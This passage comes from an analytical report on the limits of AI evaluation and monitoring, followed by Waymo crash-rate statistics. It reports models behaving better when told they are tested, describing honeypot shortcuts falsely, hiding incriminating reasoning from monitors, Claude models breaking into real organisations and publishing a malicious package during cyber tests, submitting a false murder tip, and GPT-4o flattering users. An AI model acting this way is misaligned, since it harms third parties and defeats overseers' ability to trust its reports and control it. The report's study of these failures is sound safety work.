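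A model may also detect that a prompt looks like a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) looked for this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They built the probes from 16 pairs of prompts that were identical except for wording about, for example, whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. In each of six open models, the probe at the best layer separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

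The same models hardly ever wrote about being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier, and used another model to check them for signs of test awareness. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The few signs it did find were not concentrated on the prompts with the highest probe scores for being test-like. The correlation between these signs and the probe scores was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no higher than for a probe pointing in a random direction.

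In this comparison, benchmark prompts differ from users' prompts in topic, style and length as well as in purpose, so a probe could separate them without detecting anything about testing. Building the probes from matched pairs makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test gives misleading results only if it then acts differently. Experiments have produced conflicting findings on how often this happens and in which direction the behaviour changes.

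Nayan and colleagues gave one small model 2,587 pairs of requests, identical except that one version presented the situation as real and the other as hypothetical. The model flatly refused 16.5% of the "real" requests and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in ambiguous answers, while clear compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. A hypothetical situation is not the same as a test, but if the model treated tests as hypothetical, it would refuse less often in tests than in real use and so look less safe than it is.

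They then gave 35 models 200 harmful requests under several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, as expected if models behave better under test. But it fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when the prompt stated that the situation was real. Of 140 comparisons between a framing and the plain request, 21 showed a statistically significant change. The largest increase was in Qwen2-7B, which complied 30 percentage points more often under a hypothetical framing.

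The study also found that the models best at sorting transcripts were the least affected by the framings (rank correlation −0.79). When the researchers altered a Llama model's activations to make a prompt register as a test, the model complied with more harmful requests. Altering them in the opposite direction made it safer. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are an "optimistic upper bound" on safety, but their results support that only for some models and framings.

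*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews other work and finds it just as divided. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about evaluation changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to open reasoning models and found small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem found effects that differed between models in size and direction.

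In a small, informal experiment, a current model behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the pattern that worries evaluators. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a honeypot test, a task that offers the model a tempting shortcut it should not take. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line told it that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

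The author, peralice, calls this work very tentative. It covers one task, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work, so the typical effect may be smaller. Still, an evaluator who ran only the labelled version would have measured about a fifth of the rate found without the label.

On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought the flagged runs were grader errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. Comparing them with the code showed that the descriptions were false.

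### What developers report about current models

Developers have acknowledged the problem for more than a year. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the outside testers Apollo Research could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained its low rates of deception, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic then withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone or frame them for a crime. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic explained that the model often said it was being tested. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic wrote that it did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in similar real situations. Heidari and colleagues describe a later case in which, for the same reason, an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict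 on a leading model's alignment.

The 2026 system cards report more awareness of being tested but give little information about its effects. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For its system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

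These figures come from a post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, who objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The omission is serious because a reader who knows only that awareness shaped 43% of the audits can't tell whether to trust the clean ones less. Running the same scenarios with and without cues that they are tests, as peralice did for one task, would partly answer this.

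OpenAI studies a broader category that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The company considers this reasoning a prerequisite for getting around monitoring, though not harmful in itself. It also warns that the reasoning may not remain visible in what a model writes.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This makes the fall in flags weaker evidence of improvement, because the monitor may be missing more misbehaviour. The evidence that Astra reveals less in its reasoning comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors,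 so those tests show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do.

### What written reasoning adds

A model's chain of thought can show things that its answers don't. If a model writes that a scenario looks staged, the evaluator learns that the result may not carry over to real use, even if the final answer is faultless. In the honeypot case, reasoning that weighed up the shortcut would help a reviewer tell a deliberate choice from a mistake.

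The absence of such remarks is much weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute compared two Anthropic models in a study that Donnelly and colleagues cite. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned testing unprompted in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

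The institute's question may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while working. Neither figure therefore gives the share of tests that the model recognised at the time. Spontaneous remarks give a lower bound, which can be safely compared across models only if the models are equally likely to mention in writing that they have recognised a test.

### What internal probes add

Probes of a model's internals could in principle detect recognition that the model never writes down. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish honest answers from strategically deceptive ones, and Seth and Sankarapu cite their AUROC scores of 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. Nayan and colleagues found that a model's internals can hold information missing from its output. When they reworded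 a set of questions about oversight, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe of its hidden states trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98.

At the bank, a probe that flagged 1% of honest answers would raise about 1,000 false alarms a month. A larger problem is that it is hard to tell whether a probe detects concealment that nobody staged. To measure its sensitivity, researchers need cases in which they know what the model recognised, and they don't have that knowledge for an ordinary model.

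Donnelly and colleagues built a model to supply such cases. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its final answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. The sign serves as the ground truth for whether the model took the prompt for a test. The table shows how often the sign appeared on five sets of prompts under different instructions.

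| Prompts | Test status not stated | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Safety questions (one part of SG-Bench) | 1.1% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Real users' messages (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The sign responds to the idea of a test, since a sentence in the instructions could nearly always remove it. Without such a sentence, the model relied on exam-like format and missed most tests made up of harmful requests.

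The researchers then used the model's activations to try to predict the sign before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, 22 readings from a method that translates activations into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods had access to the sign's meaning. Across four sets of prompts, the best median AUROC was 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the readings and 0.63 for the second model. On one set, all three methods were close to chance.

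This was meant to be an easy case, because the model relied on conspicuous cues and showed in its answers that it had recognised a test. The low scores are therefore discouraging, but they come from one model trained in one way. The ground truth is also imperfect, because a missing sign does not prove that the model failed to notice the test. On the safety questions, it usually omitted the sign even when told outright in its instructions that it was being tested. Some of the probes' apparent errors may therefore have been correct.

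Probes for deception and probes for test recognition are designed to detect different properties, so a result from one does not refute a result from the other. But a probe that scores well on staged lies may still miss other kinds of concealment. Each probe needs its own validation, preferably on cases its designers did not choose.

### Who can look inside, and what they find

Outside evaluators usually can't examine a model's activations. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors who can only send queries and read replies will miss problems that wider access would expose. With the model's weights, an auditor can run stronger attacks, examine internal computations and retrain the model to see what behaviour emerges. With documents and data from its development, the auditor can also work out where to look for problems. Seth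 and Sankarapu adapt this work into a scale of access.

| Level | What the investigator can use |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's replies to queries |
| Outside-the-box | Documents such as system cards and summaries of training data |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as activations, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| White-box | All the weights, the training data and the training process |
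| State-embedded | Whatever a government can demand under its legal powers |

The bank has the first level and part of the second. According to Seth and Sankarapu, independent evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR, which test leading models before release, also work mostly at the behavioural level. However, the UK's institute has had grey-box access to some models.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested how investigators' access to a model affects whether they can find its hidden objective. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even where users would not want it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which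 could only query the model, did not.

The result shows that investigators can find a concealed aim, which the argument about identical records might seem to rule out. They succeeded partly because they could examine more than the record. But the result does not show that interpretability made the difference, because the fourth team lacked both the training data and the weights, and the successful teams used that data as well as internal analysis. With only four teams, chance is also a possible explanation. If access made no difference and exactly one team had to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the restricted team.

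The search was also easier than a real one because the teams knew they were taking part in an exercise and had good reason to expect to find something. An auditor of the bank's assistant would not know whether it had a hidden aim, and would have to decide when to stop looking. Running the same methods on models with and without planted aims would show how strongly an unsuccessful search suggests that a model has no hidden aim.

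### How far the argument reaches

Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem. A model that can't tell a tester from a customer must either abandon its aim with everyone or risk the bank seeing it act on that aim. Real conversations also lack the exam format that makes many tests recognisable. In the experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, the model took 14.8% of real users' messages for tests, compared with nearly all the exam questions. Some of the messages it took for tests may well have resembled them, since people often try to break public chatbots.

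But ordinary use seldom presents the situations that most worry evaluators. A bank's customers don't offer its assistant a chance to copy itself to another computer, so millions of their conversations provide little evidence of whether it would take one. A model could also treat every situation as monitored, and so behave well in both tests and ordinary use until it detected evidence that no one was watching.

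Defenders of behavioural testing reply that a safety case can combine tests with monitoring and with limits on what the system can do, as in aviation and medicine. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers in those fields know comparatively well how their products fail, and that physics or chemistry restricts the conditions in which the products are used. They accept the defenders' argument for claims that evaluators can break down into measurable parts.

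A related approach, known as AI control, uses safeguards designed to keep risk low even if the model is working against them, so it does not depend on knowing the model's aims. The bank could have a separate program check each recommended loan against the customer's needs and block unsuitable ones. Customers would have some protection whether or not the assistant had a hidden aim, and the bank could test the program by feeding it bad recommendations. Seth and Sankarapu regard control as a complement to internal evidence, because some laws apply to the model itself rather than to the safeguards around it.

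They say the strongest objection to their own proposal is that evidence from internals may be just as fragile. A probe can give the same reading every time without detecting the computation that matters. They therefore want three kinds of internal evidence to agree. A probe would have to reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on held-out cases. A separate experiment would have to identify components that change the model's behaviour when disabled. A comparison of the model before and after safety training would have to show that the relevant structure emerged during that training. An independent verifier would repeat the work and publish the outcome, whatever it was. They think probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiment are feasible today on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of tests is not yet feasible on the largest models.

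Agreement between three methods is weaker evidence if they all miss the same hidden aims. They could, because researchers validate all three on aims and deceptions that someone planted or staged, and an aim that arose unplanned in training might look different inside the model. The share of hidden aims that no current method would detect limits how far a clean result can reduce suspicion, just as q does in the formula above. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that, if trials of internal evidence fail, governments narrow the safety claims they ask developers to substantiate.

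## What monitoring of deployed language models has found

Concealment is hard to detect from behaviour, but many failures leave plain evidence in a log and go unnoticed because nobody has looked. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published several accounts of what they found in their own records. Most of these accounts cover models that the companies were testing or using internally, where staff can read whole traces. Developers mostly study customers' conversations in aggregate, to protect privacy.

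### Break-ins that came to light months later

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

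The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and gained access to a database of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

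The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for up to about three months before the July review. Anthropic could reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package automatically, but Anthropic learned of Claude's involvement only from the review.

That review also missed an incident. In September, Anthropic reported that the review, which relied on an AI agent, had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to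 review. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents before it designed the wider search, so they were not an independent test.

The traces showed what the models had done, but not why. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this on the models' chain of thought, in which they repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Six weeks later, the company withdrew the explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

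Anthropic changed its view after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw single results from the run, without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing the task.

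Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's chain of thought after a run. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor that compared the model's actions with network logs would not have relied on the model's account of its environment.

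Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes further cases, which the UK AI Security Institute found in its tests of Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access for these tests, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

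### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, which the company published on 9 October. It sorts them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
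- using URL-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case involving a police form for tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached the form and submitted a message saying that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of a suspect.

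Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September, 72 days later. According to police and press accounts, the company told the department on 7 October, but Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to police, who found it only after Anthropic called.

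A monitor that only enforced Anthropic's written instructions might have allowed the tip. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, and the model left the name and contact fields blank. Someone reading the trace would still have seen the problem at once, because a language model cannot have witnessed anything near a murder scene.

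It is less clear whether the model meant to deceive. Anthropic says the model appeared to be producing example content rather than misleading anyone to achieve a goal, but adds that further analysis may change its view of these cases. Either way, the police had to treat the message as false information.

Anthropic has since built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases it described. This shows that the tools work on known failures, but gives little indication of how many unfamiliar ones they would catch. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring is reliable.

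### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic, with four automated layers and a human response. The automated layers are, in order, probes that read a model's activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The probes go beyond behavioural monitoring because they use the model's internal workings.

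OpenAI checks its monitoring system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. But none of the system's layers can flag a run that never reaches them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside test for METR, reported gaps in the system's coverage as of July. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A monitor that received 70% of an organisation's runs and caught 90% of the failures in them would catch only 63% of all failures, if failures were equally common in the runs it did not receive.

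Rates from this kind of monitoring also need a unit. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates per completion, or piece of model output. Anthropic's monitors found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%.

An agent may produce hundreds of completions during one task. If each completion independently had exactly a 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, a task of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one circumvention. Failures probably cluster in a few tasks, which would make the share of affected tasks smaller. The figures also count only failures that the monitors detected, so the true rates could be higher.

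### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, customers' use exposed a different kind of failure in GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An OpenAI update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

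Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-deployment evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. It released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

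The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Monitoring after release worked far faster here than in the searches for break-ins, probably because millions of people could see the flattery for themselves.

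The A/B tests had measured whether users liked the replies. A reply that encourages someone to quit a job on impulse may please that person at the time, but the rating cannot show whether the advice was good. Ratings may also have helped cause the fault. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, blames training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI partly blames those ratings too, but also mentions other changes, including to how the model used memory, which had each looked beneficial separately.

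OpenAI said it would in future be willing to block a release because of qualitative warnings even when the metrics looked good. Its researchers have also tried to learn more from users' reactions than ratings show. An OpenAI post on finding unknown failures describes using a reasoning model to search conversations for subtle signs that an answer did not help, including signs that users themselves may not recognise. At the bank, a customer who asks the same question about a fee three times may be reacting to a bad answer without ever complaining. The model may find no sign of failure, however, when a customer believes a wrong answer and leaves satisfied.

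### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Reading customers' conversations to find problems would intrude on their privacy. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described an alternative in *Clio* (2024). A language model extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar conversations, and a model writes a short description of each group. The system then removes groups with too few users or conversations and checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst sees the groups and their sizes instead of the conversations.

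Analysing many conversations together can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used Clio to identify a network of automated accounts that were generating spam to influence search engines. The accounts used similarly structured prompts, but none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Clio also helped find mistakes by the company's safety classifiers, which had missed some harmful requests for translation and wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs.

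Later studies applied this approach to specific concerns. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, advice or companionship. In a 2026 study, Anthropic looked for potentially disempowering conversations, in which an AI may distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the kind of distortion. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, which fits what happened with GPT-4o.

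The word "potential" matters because a transcript may show Claude drafting a message that a user plans to send to a partner, but it usually doesn't show whether the user sent it or regretted it. Measuring harm would take evidence from outside the conversation, such as interviews with users.

A pattern across conversations also can't show what happened in any one of them. If the bank finds that questions about early repayment doubled after an update, it has a reason to investigate, but it needs a particular customer's trace and loan contract to check whether that customer got the right answer. The rule that removes small groups may also hide rare failures, such as two occasions on which the assistant revealed one customer's balance to another.

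Privacy protections also limit who can check the results. Anthropic lets outside researchers submit questions to a newer system called Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic, the raw data and all computation stay on its servers, and researchers receive only aggregated outputs, which staff review first. Researchers therefore have to trust that the system classified the conversations correctly. Anthropic could let them test this without exposing anyone's conversations by having them run the same system on synthetic conversations whose correct classifications are already known.

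### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Company reports and news stories often give the number of incidents found. To calculate a rate, a reader also needs to know how many opportunities there were for an incident. The searches for break-ins by Claude show how much the rate depends on what counts as an opportunity.

| Search | Runs with incidents | Records searched | Incident runs as a share of records |
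|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's July search | 6 | 141,006 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's September search | 7 | About 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |

The figures in the last two rows differ nearly 3,000-fold, although they count almost the same incidents. The September search included non-cyber tests, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents, most of which gave a model no occasion to attack anyone. The institute's figure covers one model in tests that invited an attack and had internet access. The institute may also have counted more than break-ins as unsanctioned actions. None of the three figures is the chance that Claude will misbehave for an ordinary customer, because customers do not usually ask it to break into a network.

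The number of incidents found also depends on how many transcripts are searched. Anthropic's count rose from three to four between July and September. The added incident predated the other three, so the increase came entirely from searching more transcripts and did not indicate that Claude had become more dangerous.

Better monitoring can raise the number of recorded incidents even as a system becomes safer. Suppose the bank's engineers improve the assistant between January and June, and also replace its monitor. Staff check every flag and count only the real incidents.

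| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 400 |
| Share of wrong answers that the monitor catches | 10% | 80% |
| Incidents counted | 100 | 320 |

Wrong answers fall by 60% but the incident count more than triples, so a manager rewarded for low counts would have an incentive to keep the old monitor.

If the bank still has January's traces, it can run the new monitor on them. It would find about 800 wrong answers, and comparing that with June's 320 gives the correct 60% fall. This works only if the new monitor catches January's errors as well as it catches June's. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar check, in which Anthropic ran new monitors over older transcripts. Anthropic found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox, the enclosure meant to keep it away from other systems, to reach something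 it should not have. But that finding covers only tests that Anthropic had run inside its own sandbox tools, and the July break-ins took place in environments that an outside partner had built.

Published incident counts also depend on what developers disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on concerning behaviour from the previous six months. One report may cover many events, and OpenAI decides which ones meet its criteria, so the number of reports does not measure how often its models misbehaved. A developer that published no reports might have had no incidents, or no monitor capable of finding them. New legal duties to report incidents could also raise the published numbers without any change in the models.

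Public databases of AI incidents have all these problems and also depend on what journalists choose to cover, since some, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on news reports. A false murder tip to the police is an unusual story with a named city and a well-known company, and it received international coverage within days. Slightly wrong loan quotes given to thousands of customers would probably receive none, even if the combined losses were larger. Companies can use these databases to learn what kinds of failure occur and decide what to test for. But a yearly rise in entries could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more press interest, and the entries alone can't separate these causes.

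## Self-driving cars: crash rates and traffic law

Calculating a crash rate for driverless cars requires the number of crashes and the distance driven, and outsiders can sometimes see both. Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report crashes of their automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also publishes the distance its cars have driven without a human driver. Probably no other use of AI has a fuller public record of behaviour.

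### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

On its safety web page, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles there without a driver. The table lists their crashes, regardless of fault, alongside the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

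| Kind of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | about 58 | −95% |

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where its cars drive. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crash rates vary within a county, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.

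Waymo must report even minor crashes, but human drivers often don't report theirs. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, because it has no estimate of how many go unreported.

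A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or the vehicles in them. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts only its own cars and their miles, so it compares its rate with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile. Using the number of crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

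All three differences in the table are much too large to be due to chance. The smallest count, three serious crashes, is compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine over this distance, which would still be 85% below the benchmark. The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which the page shows as a 100% reduction, but average drivers would have averaged only about two over the same 8.6 million miles there and would have had none about 15% of the time.

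For some types of crash, Waymo's cars also show no statistically significant difference from the benchmark. They had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 for the benchmark, and 19 secondary crashes, against 30. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and its cars had 48% fewer of these than the benchmark.

The benchmark covers all drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car could be safer than that average and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also says the comparison is not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that before releasing software, using a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

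### What the insurers' institute found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin.

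The researchers faced the same mismatch in reporting. They removed crashes that a person would probably not have reported to the police, rather than raising the human figures. After discarding duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, they had 736 crashes from several companies, all on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a person would have reported 22% of these. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. The remaining crashes included 64 involving driverless Waymo cars.

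With 64 crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The researchers' judgments about which crashes to keep add some uncertainty.

The IIHS figure of 68% is lower than Waymo's 95% mostly because it includes crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's covers only serious injuries and deaths. For crashes with any injury, the two sources give almost the same figure.

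| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes a person would report to the police | – | −68% |
| Crashes with any injury | −82% | −81% |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | −95% | – |
| Austin | −84% (any injury) | +4% (police-reportable) |

This agreement is reassuring because IIHS does not operate the cars. But the two results are not independent, since both use the crash reports that Waymo files with NHTSA and the mileage that Waymo chooses to publish.

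The IIHS figure of 4% for Austin comes from few miles and few crashes, because Waymo began only limited operation there in 2024. It is therefore poor evidence of whether the cars drove better or worse than people in Austin. It also need not contradict Waymo's figure, which covers 21 million miles and a different kind of crash.

IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes of vehicles run by Cruise and ten by Zoox, but outsiders can't tell whether those counts are high for the distance driven, because companies don't have to report their mileage and only Waymo does. IIHS concludes that the federal reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a much larger fleet.

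### How many miles it takes to bound a death rate

Waymo's page puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, so it gives no separate death rate. Because deaths are much rarer than injuries, estimating that rate reliably also takes far more driving.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars must travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

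Estimating a self-driving car's fatality rate takes more driving than showing that the rate is below a given limit. At 95% confidence, the relative margin of error in a count of deaths is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the count, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. If self-driving cars had the same fatality rate as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count.

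Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost equal the first distance and are about 3% of the second. The first distance is enough only if nobody has died. Waymo's category contains three crashes, and anywhere from none to all of them may have been fatal. The upper bound on the rate is about 1.1 per 100 million miles if none were fatal, which is roughly the human figure, and about 2.9 if all three were. Neither result would show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

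That could change soon if the cars have no more fatal crashes. A fleet with one fatal crash needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and a fleet with three needs about 711 million. Waymo drove roughly 170 million miles in the year to June 2026, so it could pass 711 million in under three years. Estimating the fatal crash rate to within 20% would take about 50 years at that pace.

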